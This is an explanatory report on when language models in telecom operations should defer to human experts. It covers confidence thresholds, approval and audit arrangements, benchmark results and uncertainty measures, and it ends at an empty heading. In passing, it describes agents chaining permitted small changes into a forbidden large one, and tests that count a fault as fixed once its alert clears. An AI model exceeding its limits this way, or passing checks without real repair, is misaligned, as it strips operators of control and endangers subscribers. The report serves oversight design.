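# Deferring to human experts when language models work in telecommunications and other mission-critical settings

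## What does it mean for a language model to defer to a human expert?

Deferral means handing a case to a human expert instead of using an automated system's output unreviewed. Machine-learning researchers have studied it for well over a decade, mostly for programs that sort inputs into categories. Telecom operators now use large language models, the programs behind chatbots, to answer engineers' questions, find the causes of faults and draft changes to equipment. They need deferral because the models make mistakes, and a mistaken change to a telephone network can cut off emergency calls. Someone has to decide which outputs a person must see before the system uses them, and what that person should do with them.

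A small experiment in Singapore shows a language model deferring to a human operator. In *LLM-Based Net Analyzer rApp for Explainable and Safe Automation*, Ngo, Ngo and colleagues (2026) had a robot dog stream video over 5G while it walked back and forth across the border between two indoor cells. They deliberately chose bad handover settings (the rules for when a device switches from one cell to the next), so the connection bounced between the cells and the video stuttered. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, received a batch of switching events and judged them abnormal. It requested the logs, which showed switches over signal differences of less than one decibel, and attributed the problem to over-sensitive settings. It then drafted new settings, including a wait of 320 milliseconds before a switch instead of 100, and stopped. After the operator typed "Approve", separate software made the change,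 and the video steadied. (The published dialogue is simplified, and the values that finally went to the base stations differ from those in it.) The test had only one planted fault and one run each way, so it doesn't show how often such a model would be right.

When the same model handles a real alarm, the software around it can apply the model's draft, ask someone, or do nothing. Doing nothing can be unsafe because the fault continues. Ngo and colleagues' system always asks, regardless of the draft's quality, which works for one robot dog. In *Reliable LLM-Based Edge-Cloud-Expert Cascades for Telecom Knowledge Systems*, Hou, Park and colleagues (2025) consider a system that answers technical questions all day. Such a system has to ask selectively because, they argue, sending every query to an expert is neither scalable nor affordable.

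### How a telecom network is run

A mobile network has a radio part (the base stations that phones connect to), a transport part (mostly optical fibre) that carries traffic between sites, and a core that identifies subscribers and sets up their calls and data sessions. Staff monitor and repair it from a network operations centre. AT&T opened an early one in New York in 1962, according to *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). In the first centres, staff watched large electronic status boards and decided when to step in. Automatic alarms later took over much of the monitoring, but staff still diagnosed problems and handled risky changes.

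*Large language models for optical network O&M* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the daily operation and maintenance (O&M) of fibre networks. A central management system displays alarms and sends commands to the equipment. One fault can set off many alarms, so the operator first has to work out which alarm points to the cause and which ones merely follow from it, and then explain the fault to a field technician, often by voice. For planned changes, engineers follow written step-by-step procedures, usually at night when traffic is low. Adding a single optical channel takes several hours, partly because engineers must check that the existing channels still work. Operators already sorted work by risk long before they had language models. For example, they class deleting a channel as high-risk because an engineer may remove an unrelated one by accident.

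### Scores, thresholds and two error rates

To defer only some of its outputs, a system needs a way to rank them, usually a confidence score that indicates how likely each output is to be right. The designer picks a threshold, and the system uses outputs that score at or above it and defers the rest to a human expert.

Coverage is the share of cases that the system handles without human review. The automated error rate is the share of wrong outputs among those cases, and the overall error rate is the share of wrong outcomes among all cases, reviewed and unreviewed. Technical papers usually call the automated error rate "selective risk". *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines selective risk as the expected loss given that the system answers, which equals the automated error rate if each wrong answer has a loss of one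 and each right answer has a loss of zero.

Ten invented fault diagnoses, in order of score, make the difference visible:

| Case | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Model's diagnosis | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

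Moving the threshold gives the following results. The last two columns differ only in reviewer accuracy, the probability that the expert resolves a deferred case correctly.

| Threshold | Deferred | Coverage | Automated error rate | Overall error rate, expert always right | Overall error rate, expert right 9 times in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 100% | 40% (4 of 10) | 40% | 40% |
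| 0.60 | I, J | 80% | 25% (2 of 8) | 20% | 22% |
| 0.75 | G to J | 60% | 17% (1 of 6) | 10% | 14% |
| 0.90 | E to J | 40% | 25% (1 of 4) | 10% | 16% |
| 0.92 | D to J | 30% | 0% (0 of 3) | 0% | 7% |
| 0.99 | all | 0% | undefined | 0% | 10% |

At a threshold of 0.60, the expert reviews two cases, both of which the model got wrong, so the review is worthwhile. At 0.75, the expert also gets H, which the model got right. Raising the threshold to 0.90 increases the automated error rate from 17% to 25%, because E and F, both correct, go to the expert while D, the confident mistake, stays in the smaller automated group. A stricter threshold tends to lower the error rate among the remaining cases, but it isn't guaranteed to do so at each step. At 0.99, the automated error rate is undefined because no cases are automated, a point that *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes about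 systems that never answer.

The last column shows that sending all ten cases to an expert who is right nine times in ten gives an average error rate of 10%, while sending only seven gives 7%. The model had already got the other three, A, B and C, right, so a fallible reviewer could only introduce errors there. Review lowers the overall error rate when the reviewer is more likely than the model to be right on the cases reviewed, and raises it when the reviewer is less likely to be right.

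The two rates are linked by simple arithmetic:

overall error rate = coverage × automated error rate + (1 − coverage) × (1 − reviewer accuracy)

At a threshold of 0.75, with the fallible expert, the overall error rate is 0.6 × 1/6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.14. This rate can be low even when the system gets many of its automated cases wrong. For example, a system that automates one case in ten and gets half of those wrong has an overall error rate of only 5%, provided the experts make no mistakes. Anyone who quotes an error rate for such a system needs to say whether it covers all cases or only the automated ones. Hou and colleagues set their limit on the overall rate, and they treat the expert's judgement as correct by definition, so every deferred case counts as a success.

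Their design is also an example of a cascade, in which a query goes first to a small model, then if necessary to a stronger one, and then to a human expert. The small model runs on hardware near the user. It gets a confidence score and an uncertainty score, which measures, for instance, how much its answers disagree when the system rewords the prompt. High disagreement suggests that the model lacks knowledge of the subject, so the query moves to a larger model in the cloud. That model is scored in the same two ways, and if either score fails the test, the query goes to a person. When the small model seems to have the relevant knowledge but its confidence score is still low, the query skips the cloud and goes straight to the expert, because the question itself may be ambiguous and need a person to clarify it. Hou and colleagues assume that a human answer costs far more than a cloud answer,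 and that a cloud answer costs more than one from the small model. Where the thresholds should be set depends on the size of these differences.

### What the expert does with the case

"A human is in the loop" can describe at least four different jobs. Safety depends on whether the person can stop a wrong output before it takes effect, and the arrangement is a fallback if they can.

In Hou and colleagues' cascade, the expert answers in place of the model, so the doubtful output never reaches the user. This is the fullest form of fallback, but it is also the most work for the expert, who has to solve the problem from the beginning and needs the alarms, logs and network map to do it. *When should we trust the annotation?*, a 2026 paper on identifying molecules, allows a rejected prediction to be kept as a lower-confidence candidate for an expert to handle. But an expert who starts from that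 candidate is partly checking the model's answer rather than solving the problem independently.

When an expert approves the output before use, as the operator did in Singapore, the expert's whole job is to check it. *A Framework for LLM Agent-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop* (Cui, Xing and Zhang, 2026) describes what that involves. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document for discussion among network researchers, not a standard. In its framework, software first confirms that the draft configuration is valid in form and that the model has permission to propose it. A valid configuration can still be dangerous, for example if the model used stale measurements or picked the wrong group of customers. So the operator has to judge whether the data are fresh and complete, how much of the network the change affects, and whether it conflicts with planned maintenance or a promise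 to a customer, which may not be in any database the model can access. Each draft configuration comes with a confidence score from 0 to 100, but Cui and colleagues consider such scores insufficient by themselves.

Approval is a fallback as long as nothing happens without it and the approver knows enough to refuse. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 framework that grades agents by the user's role, lists "meaningless approvals" among the open problems of the approver role. Small design choices also matter. The text of Cui and colleagues' draft gives the operator four options (approve, modify, reject or defer), but the sample data format at the end has codes for only the first three, so an operator who is unsure would have no code to enter.

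AT&T's agents, which are language models that plan steps and operate other software, come closer to letting the expert take over midway. *Bringing Agentic Power to Bear Across AT&T's Entire Business* (Markus, 2025) describes one agent that locates a fault, pulls the recent change logs and opens a repair ticket, and another that proposes a remedy and writes code for it, while an engineer watches and the process stops at required human checkpoints. Taking over gives the engineer control of only the remaining steps, so if the agent has already changed something, the engineer may also need a rollback, which restores the earlier configuration. The engineer must also follow the work closely enough to know when to step in, and then finish a job that may rest on the agent's mistaken starting assumptions.

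In the last arrangement, a person audits the model's actions afterwards. Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian, an agent for the radio network, searches online directories and social media for public events, checks whether nearby antennas can carry the crowd's traffic, then reallocates capacity or adjusts settings. It documents what it did, as Geelen explains in the company's launch announcement. A person who reads those records can order a rollback, find a pattern of mistakes and tighten the rules for next time. Auditing is useful, though it takes patience and good records, but it is not a fallback because the change has already reached the network. Audited cases therefore count as automated in the arithmetic above.

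### What operators use language models for

In a network, some mistakes matter far more than others, depending mostly on what happens between the model's output and the equipment. The ten-case example left this out by treating every mistake as equal.

A wrong answer about a technical standard has no effect until an engineer relies on it, and the engineer can look up the clause first. A wrong diagnosis does more harm because it can send a technician to the wrong site while the real fault continues, or prompt a repair for a problem that does not exist. Diagnosis tools also now do more than read alarms. *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Telecom Root Cause Analysis (RCA)* (2026) contrasts a chatbot, which has only the information in its prompt, with an agent that can run a simulation to estimate what a configuration change would do. The simulation gives the agent a chance to catch a wrong diagnosis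 before anyone acts on it.

A configuration mistake affects everyone the equipment serves. Rollback limits the damage but does not restore the calls that have already failed. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) describes a shift from early deployments, which summarised events or built database queries, to agents that plan several steps and change configurations directly. If such an agent misreads something early, the error affects every later step, and nobody is there to catch it in between. Susan White of the software supplier Netcracker, a panellist in TahawulTech's *What role will AI Agents play in network operations?*, warned that a successful fix could "create ten more faults somewhere else".

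Operators disagree about how much agents should do without people. On the same panel, BT's head of mobile networks thought it too early to let agents run unsupervised because of the risk of faults, and Swisscom's lead architect said that the company uses agents only "in very restricted cases". Deutsche Telekom has gone further. Geelen, in *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience*, reports that RAN Guardian triggered more than 100 corrective actions on its own at Christmas markets in its first month. Neither announcement gives the number of those actions that were mistaken, so their error rate can't be calculated. Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, finds that agents across the industry mainly analyse data, identify faults and recommend actions, with execution without people as the longer-term aim. Philippe Ensarguet of Orange describes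 a similar path in RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026), in which agents first assist people, then recommend, then act within set boundaries, and the operator has to earn trust at each step.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because RAN Guardian's actions are modest. During the Carnival season, 611 mobile sites served the events it had identified, and it adjusted only the five that reached peak load. S&P Global (2026) expects the clearest early successes where an operator can keep the agent's actions bounded, reversible and auditable. Retuning a busy cell for an afternoon seems to meet all three conditions. Deleting an optical channel is equally auditable, but deleting the wrong one stops its traffic before anyone can review the action.

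## Which telecom tasks should go to a person however confident the model is?

An operator can require human approval for deleting an optical channel, whatever the model's confidence score. The same rule makes sense for any change that is hard to undo, affects many users, could stop emergency calls or can't be tested first. The rule depends on the action, so it stays valid when a better model arrives. It doesn't settle how far to trust models with other tasks. The main evidence on that comes from benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with known answers.

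### How well models do each step of a repair

*TeleCom-Bench* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark that covers the handling of a network problem from the engineer's first request to the repair plan. The team works for ZTE, a Chinese equipment maker. The team's agents first dealt with faults and overloads in live commercial networks, and the team kept only the runs that measurably improved service without setting off new alarms. Senior engineers reviewed those runs, which then supplied 5,236 questions of six kinds. Another 17,442 questions test telecom knowledge. The team tested eight models, none from OpenAI or Anthropic.

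| Task | What the model has to do | Lowest score | Highest score | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent recognition | Classify the engineer's request | 92.69% | 94.52% | 94.52% |
| Entity extraction | Pick out places, equipment and times | 81.25% | 99.72% | 99.72% |
| Event verification | Confirm from network data that the problem exists | 12.95% | 81.85% | 72.72% |
| Tool invocation | Call the right software with the right settings | 45.54% | 94.06% | 45.54% |
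| Root cause diagnosis | Find the cause from alarms and measurements | 26.63% | 71.49% | 71.49% |
| Solution generation | Write a repair plan that software can execute | 4.67% | 30.72% | 4.67% |

Of the eight models tested, Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, was the best at finding causes and the worst at writing repairs. Xiao and colleagues call the drop from diagnosis to repair an "execution wall" and conclude that current models diagnose faults competently but fail as field engineers. They describe the wall as universal, but only two of the eight models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2, meet their definition of it, a gap of more than 50 percentage points. Qwen3-235B's diagnosis score is an average of 99.52% on one set of faults and 43.46% on another.

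### Is the gap in the models or in the marking?

Xiao and colleagues give a repair plan credit only if it exactly matches the reference answer in content and format, so a different plan that would also clear the fault gets none. In their worked example, a base station has an alarm caused by fragmented capacity for radio signals, and the question includes the remedy, a command that clears the fragments. In several of the printed answers, the models choose the right tool and then check whether the alarm has gone. These answers differ in whether they also check the alarm beforehand and in which variant of the command they use. The paper nevertheless presents the example as a failure by all seven models shown.

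The detailed scores also suggest a problem with the marking. Gemini 2.5 gets 44.39% of repair plans right in Chinese but only 0.45% in English. A model is unlikely to know how to repair a base station in only one language, so its English answers probably broke the required format. Qwen3-235B's overall score of 4.67% is also doubtful, because the paper's breakdown gives it zero in both languages.

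Strict marking is partly fair, because a wrong parameter can make a sensible plan useless if other software will execute it. Some of the models also invented commands or offered general advice where the task called for steps. But the score measures agreement with one reference plan, and nobody ran the rejected plans to see whether they worked, so it is a poor estimate of how often a model's repair would fail. Xiao and colleagues also say that autonomous use requires 95%, but they give no source for the figure.

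A better test is to apply the configuration and see what the network does. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, August 2026) did this with 480 tasks on emulated networks, which run real router software without real customers. The agent had up to 20 turns to inspect the routers, change them, check the effect and correct its mistakes. Hidden tests then examined the network's behaviour. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed every test on 85.2% of the tasks. Its average test score was 0.96, but its changes scored only 0.80 for overlap with the reference configuration, so many of them worked without matching the reference. This shows how much a score can depend on the marking method, but it doesn't overturn Xiao and colleagues' finding, because these were textbook routing tasks and not base-station repairs.

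Tests of behaviour can also err by passing faulty work. Liu and colleagues warn that a configuration can pass all their checks and still cause harm that no check covers, such as broken connections elsewhere in the network. *Incident-Arena* (2026) notes that ITBench, a benchmark for IT operations, counts a problem as solved once its alert clears, even though the fault may remain.

### Scores from newer models

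The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, runs a public leaderboard of telecom tests. *TelecomGPT-R1* (2026) reports an average score of 89.6% for the model of the same name. The general-purpose models in the same comparison score much lower. Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi launched TelecomGPT-R1 on 22 June 2026 (Middle East AI News, *Khalifa University built AI model tops global telco leaderboard*, 2026). By July, AT&T's OTel 2.0, another telecom-trained model, had taken first place (Powell, *AT&T's OTel 2.0 is now live*).

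A high rank on this leaderboard is little evidence that a model can repair a network. Open Telco AI, the GSMA initiative behind the leaderboard, lists seven tests covering standards, mathematics, tables, source code and logs, and none involves changing a network. An earlier GSMA test, TeleYAML, did require models to turn a request into a configuration. Powell reports in *GSMA Open-Telco LLM Benchmarks ranks frontier AI models for Telco AI* that the best models scored under 30 on it in late 2025.

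*CTBench* (2026) provides the most useful comparison with human experts. Yan, Dai and colleagues, most of them at Huawei, built its 234 tasks from real maintenance cases on equipment from several makers. The agent types diagnostic commands and receives the recorded replies. It has to find the cause of a fault in 126 tasks and work out the path that traffic takes in the other 108. Five experts each did a fifth of the same tasks.

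| Published | Test | Model | Score | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | TeleYAML: request to configuration | Best models | Under 30 | – |
| May 2026 | TeleCom-Bench: repair plans | Doubao-pro | 30.72% | – |
| June 2026 | GSMA leaderboard average | TelecomGPT-R1 | 89.6% | – |
| September 2026 | GSMA leaderboard average | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.6% | – |
| September 2026 | GSMA leaderboard average | Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.3% | – |
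| September 2026 | GSMA leaderboard average | GPT-5 | 71.9% | – |
| August 2026 | CTBench: causes | GPT-5.5 with Codex | 47.62% | 80.95% |
| August 2026 | CTBench: traffic paths | GPT-5.5 with Codex | 87.96% | 96.30% |
| August 2026 | NetConfArena: configuration | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.2% | – |

TelecomGPT-R1 scores 99% on the leaderboard's fault-finding test, where the logs come with the question. In Yan and colleagues' test, the agent has to decide what to look at, and GPT-5.5 finds all the causes in fewer than half the cases. It often names the right kind of fault on the wrong device. On 19 tasks where the direct command was unavailable and the agent had to infer the fault from other evidence, its accuracy was 37%, compared with 74% when it was given the direct evidence.

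In 47 of the 60 tasks that GPT-5.5 diagnosed correctly, it had not run all the checks that the experts considered necessary. A reviewer who wants to be sure of those diagnoses has to run the missing checks. The experts themselves needed 40 to 60 minutes per task and still got about one cause in five wrong.

The interface between an agent and the equipment can matter as much as the model. In a September 2026 pilot, *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) gave the same model the same change to make through two interfaces. The model failed all six attempts with a raw command line and succeeded in all six with an interface that accepts only well-formed service requests, checks the result and rolls back failures. *ANI-Gamut* also cites OperAID, a test of repairs to a 5G core, in which access to tools for observing the network raised an agent's success from 11% to 61%. The pilot tested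 only one change and, according to *Incident-Arena*, OperAID has only three tasks, so neither result gives a dependable success rate. Both suggest that an operator shouldn't assume that a score obtained with one set of tools will hold with another.

### Rules by type of action

Suppose a model is 99% sure of a change that would cut off 100,000 subscribers if it were wrong, and 80% sure of one that would slow service for 200. If those scores are accurate, the first change would cut off 1,000 subscribers on average, and the second would slow service for 40. A single confidence threshold of 90% would still automate the first and send the second to an engineer. A designer could set a stricter threshold for the more dangerous change, but this works only if changes scored at 99.99% really are wrong less often than those scored at 99%.

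Operators seldom have enough experience with rare and dangerous changes to show that a model makes them safely. Bracciale and colleagues plan their tests with the "rule of three", under which an agent that has done no damage in *n* independent runs could still have a true damage rate as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. To show a rate below one in 10,000, an operator would need about 30,000 runs without damage. It might collect that many for adjustments to busy cells, but it won't for changes to the way the core handles emergency calls.

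A model's confidence in an answer also doesn't account for what may change before the answer is acted on. *WirelessOpsAgent* (Lu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studies actions that were right when the model proposed them but rest on measurements that have since expired. Fixed rules outside the model decide what happens next. If trusted sources conflict, the case goes to an operator. If a source is temporarily unavailable, the system tries again, and if a measurement is too old, it waits for a new one. The action goes ahead only if every required measurement and network limit checks out. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, the rate of unsafe go-aheads was 10.3%, against 82.2% for the safest of the other methods. The benchmark's correct answers come from rules of the same kind, so the test shows that the software follows such rules well, not that the rules would catch every danger in a real network.

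Four properties of an action matter most when deciding whether a person must approve it.

Whether a change is reversible depends on its consequences as well as the settings it alters. A rollback takes seconds if the equipment is still reachable, but a change that cuts the management connection can block its own rollback. Some equipment offers a "confirmed commit", which undoes a change automatically unless someone confirms it within a set time.

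The number of users includes everyone the action could affect if it went wrong, including those on neighbouring equipment. An agent that picks the wrong object can turn a small change into a large one, so the limit has to apply to everything the agent can change rather than what it intends to change.

A rule for emergency calls is more useful if it covers only actions that could prevent the calls from connecting, for instance where no other site covers the area. Every mobile cell carries emergency calls, so if the rule covered any action on a cell, a person would have to approve everything.

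Testing may mean a simulation or a trial on a small part of the network. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* lists what a trial should specify in advance: who approves it, when it may start, which measurement to watch, what triggers a rollback and how quickly the system must respond. A trial without a rollback trigger is no different from making an unreviewed change on a smaller scale.

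Here is one way to sort five actions. Details of a particular network could move some of them.

| Action | Can it be undone? | Who could be affected? | Could it stop emergency calls? | Can it be tested first? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read alarms and logs | Nothing changes | Nobody | No | No need | Agent acts |
| Adjust a busy cell for an afternoon | Yes | Users of that cell and its neighbours | Unlikely within set limits | Yes | Agent acts within limits, staff audit |
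| Restart a board in a base station | Service returns, dropped calls don't | Users of that site | Yes, if no other site covers the area | No | Person approves, unless other sites give cover |
| Delete an optical channel | Slowly | Everyone whose traffic it carries | Yes, if it carries them | Partly, by checking for live traffic | Person approves |
| Change how the core routes emergency calls | The settings can, failed calls can't | Every subscriber | Yes | Partly, in a test network | Person approves, and a second checks |

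In the first two rows, a model's confidence score can still help decide which diagnoses or adjustments deserve a closer look. In the last two, the approver can use it to decide where to start, but the tasks still need approval however high the score is.

Software outside the model has to enforce these rules. The models in Xiao and colleagues' benchmark had 23 tools, including one that hands the job to a person when no other tool is suitable. Including that tool is sensible, but the model chooses when to use it, and a model that is wrongly confident about restarting a board won't hand the job over. Rules for individual actions can also fail because several permitted steps can add up to a forbidden one. For example, a rule that allows a minor change to one cell could let a model make major changes to a network by adjusting 500 cells in an hour, so the limits need to cover totals as well.

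### A draft procedure for human approval

The Internet-Draft by Cui and colleagues, in its July 2026 version, sets out a full path from measurement to approved change:

1. An operator or an automatic trigger starts an agent for one job, with its own identity and permissions.
2. Software collects readings from the equipment and adds explanations from manuals and data models, because a language model can misread unlabelled values.
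3. The agent retrieves relevant documents. The system records their versions and dates so that a reviewer can trace the advice.
4. The model drafts a configuration, with a confidence score and the main reasons for the change.
5. Software checks the form of the draft and the agent's permissions. If the draft fails, the agent gets the errors back and tries again.
6. The system assigns a risk level, based on the reach of the change, the type of operation, the sensitivity of the policies involved, the confidence score and how often operators have had to roll back.
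7. The operator checks the draft against the objective, the regulations and security policy, corrects it if necessary and makes a decision. The system can also show what it expects to happen if nobody acts.
8. The management system applies an approved change, and the log keeps the decision and the final command.

The text states that "Human approval MUST remain the final authority for high-impact changes," but it doesn't define "high-impact", so each operator would have to write its own list of actions. Including the confidence score in the risk level is also questionable, because high confidence could lower the rating of a dangerous change. An operator could avoid this by letting the score raise the risk level but never reduce it. The text also requires every audit record to include the risk level, but the sample data format has no field for it.

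The draft expires on 2 January 2027 and is intended only for "informational" status. A research group of the Internet Research Task Force had adopted an earlier version, *A Framework for LLM-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop* (Cui, Xing and Zhang, 2025), but it expired and the group put it on hold.

### What the industry's autonomy levels leave to people

Operators usually describe their progress with a scale from TM Forum, an industry association. Bracciale and colleagues summarise it as six levels, graded by whether people or the system set goals, gather information, analyse it, make decisions and carry them out.

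| Level | Name | What is left to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | All five, with basic monitoring tools |
| 1 | Assisted | Nearly everything, while the system executes some repetitive tasks |
| 2 | Partial autonomy | Goals, decisions and most analysis |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Goals, a share of the analysis and decisions, and anything outside the agreed conditions |
| 4 | High autonomy | Part of the goal-setting, and exceptions |
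| 5 | Full autonomy | None of the five |

The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for approval, because the system then makes the operating decisions itself. But none of the five kinds of work concerns how much damage a wrong decision would do, so an operator aiming for level 4 can't use the scale to decide whether the system may delete an optical channel. The operator could let the system make most decisions and keep a short list of actions that always need a signature.

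### How much operators allow

AT&T, BT, Swisscom and Orange are more cautious than Deutsche Telekom, whose RAN Guardian agent acts without asking a person first. Even RAN Guardian only adjusts busy cells, which is a task an agent could do within limits under the sorting above.

*Deploying agentic AI in live networks* (Pearce, 2026) reports that an industry index found few genuinely agentic systems in live networks, and that a September 2026 panel with speakers from Deutsche Telekom, Nokia and others discussed why. In March, GSMA (2026) reported that network operations account for 16% of generative AI deployments in telecoms. RCR Wireless News reported in July that Cisco, which sells network automation, includes human validation among the things that trust depends on.

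Operators argue for wider autonomy mostly because human review is slow and networks need many adjustments. When a crowd at a Christmas market overloads a cell for a few hours, a fix that waits for an engineer may arrive after the crowd has left. Experts who need most of an hour for one diagnosis can't check every adjustment in a national network. They also make mistakes, as they did in Yan and colleagues' test. For a small change that the system can undo, the delay may harm customers more than an occasional error.

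The case for keeping human approval is strongest where that reasoning fails. An engineer may have local knowledge that the model lacks. The published tests don't measure rare side effects well, and agents often reach a correct diagnosis without the evidence to justify acting on it. If a wrong change can cut off service to a city, a few minutes of review are worth the delay, provided the reviewer can spot the error.

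Both sides can accept more autonomy if the network itself limits the damage. In Bracciale and colleagues' pilot, the agent with raw command-line access failed at its task every time but didn't harm other customers' services, because the network kept each customer's traffic separate. The pilot was small, but it suggests that an operator can safely let agents do more by adding isolation, automatic rollback and limited trials, even if the model doesn't improve. These safeguards work best for services that belong to one customer or site, and help much less in the parts of the core network that all subscribers share, including those that handle emergency calls.

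## How can a system tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong?

When an operator lets a model answer questions, diagnose faults or retune busy cells without approval, the operator's software still has to pick out the outputs that an engineer should see. Nobody has the right answers yet, so the software has to base its confidence score on some other signal. The signals that are easiest to obtain come from the model itself.

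### Signals from the model

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token it could write next. The simplest signal of whether an answer is likely to be wrong is the probability of the tokens the model wrote. If a three-token diagnosis has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the whole diagnosis has a probability of 0.68, the product of the three. Longer answers get smaller products, so software often averages over the length instead. Different wordings of the same diagnosis are a bigger problem. A model that writes "fibre cut" half the time and "broken fibre" the other half gives each phrase a probability of about 0.5, even though both name the same fault.

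Stated confidence is the number a model gives when asked how sure it is of its answer. Collecting it takes one run and works with any model, so ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to compare 15 models in *ConfidenceBench*. They caution that the number may partly reflect the wording of the prompt.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Anthropic, 2022) proposed a signal called P(True). The model first answers a question. A second prompt then shows it the question and its answer and asks whether the answer is true. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the token "True". The scores improved when the prompt also included several of the model's other attempts at the question.

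The system can also ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how many answers agree. If eight of ten runs blame the same router, the score is 0.8. Counting is easy for one-word answers but not for sentences, which rarely match word for word. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this by grouping the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model can judge. In the simpler version of the method, the semantic entropy is

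H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Suppose that seven of ten answers blame a cut fibre, two a failed power supply and one a software bug. The entropy is then 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten meant the same thing and 2.30 if all ten meant different things, and the system would defer the cases with high values. The grouping can go wrong. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some answers gave a full date and others only the year, so the method treated them as conflicting and flagged a correct answer.

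| Signal | What the system must have access to | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Token probabilities | None |
| Stated confidence | The model's text | Little or none |
| P(True) | The probability of one token | One more prompt |
| Agreement | The model's text | Several runs |
| Semantic entropy | The model's text (the full version also uses token probabilities) | Several runs, then comparisons of meaning |

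*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that providers of closed reasoning models generally hide token probabilities. Operators using these models are left with stated confidence and methods that use repeated runs. An operator that runs an open model on its own hardware can use all five signals and also train a small classifier on the model's internal activations.

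### Lack of knowledge and ambiguous questions

If an engineer asks why "the Leeds site" is slow and the company has three sites in Leeds, the system should ask which one the engineer means, because even an expert couldn't answer without knowing that. If the question is about an alarm code that is new to the model, asking the engineer to clarify won't help, and the system should look the code up or defer to an expert.

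*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests whether the usual signals can handle both problems. It uses 539 questions in three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one without a detail that the model needs. It compares 16 ways of measuring uncertainty on five models, on a scale where rejecting answers at random scores 0 and rejecting exactly the wrong ones scores 1. Stated confidence scored 0.61 on the single-answer questions, 0.42 with the ambiguous ones mixed in, and 0.26 on the questions with several acceptable answers, and every other method also got worse.

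When a question has several acceptable answers, measured uncertainty rises even though any of them would do. Ambiguity lowers it, so a system can confidently answer the wrong reading of an ambiguous question. Designs like Hou and colleagues' cascade, which treats low confidence as a sign of possible ambiguity, may therefore never test many ambiguous questions for ambiguity.

A separate test for ambiguity is therefore worthwhile. One approach, described in *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) for medical questions, is to generate several clarified versions of the question and see whether the answers differ. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that information about ambiguity improved error prediction for every model and dataset it covers. Its method needs training questions labeled for ambiguity, and a telecom operator is unlikely to have many.

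### Calibration and ranking

The ten invented diagnoses in the first section had an average confidence score of 0.77, but only six were right. If confidence is calibrated, outputs scored 0.9 are right nine times in ten. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one groups the outputs into bands by score, finds the gap between the average score and the share of right answers in each band, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of outputs. Another measure, the Brier score, is the average of (score − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower values are better for both measures.

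Ranking is a different property, which concerns whether right answers score higher than wrong ones, whatever the scores are. The ROC curve shows the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that the system would accept at each threshold. The area under it, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The ten diagnoses form 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.83.

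If all ten diagnoses instead have a score of 0.6, calibration is perfect because 60% of them are right, but the AUROC is 0.5 and the score is useless for deciding which to defer. The risk-coverage curve, which plots the automated error rate against coverage, shows this. With identical scores the system can only defer at random, so the last column gives averages.

| Coverage | Automated error rate, original scores | Automated error rate, every score 0.6 |
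|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 40% |
| 80% | 25% | 40% |
| 60% | 17% | 40% |
| 40% | 25% | 40% |
| 30% | 0% | 40% |

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. If a calibration set shows that outputs scored 0.9 are right only 70% of the time, software can change their score to 0.7. This doesn't change the AUROC as long as the outputs stay in the same order, so fixing poor ranking requires a better signal.

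Farquhar and colleagues compared several signals for detecting wrong answers on 30 combinations of tasks and older open models. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, while P(True), ordinary entropy and a classifier trained on internal activations scored about 0.69 or 0.70. An AUROC of 0.79 means that when semantic entropy is used to compare a correct answer with an incorrect one, it ranks the correct answer as more likely to be wrong about one time in five.

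A recent model can rank its answers usefully while being badly calibrated. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open mathematical conjectures that it had at least an even chance of resolving, and to estimate each chance. On the 87 valid problems, its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved only 10%. The estimates still distinguished solved from unsolved problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved 24% of the problems to which it had given at least a 75% chance, and 7% of the rest. The estimates would therefore help someone choose which problems to try first, but someone who used 75% as a threshold for automation would be wrong about three times in four.

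### The twin-pass telecom study

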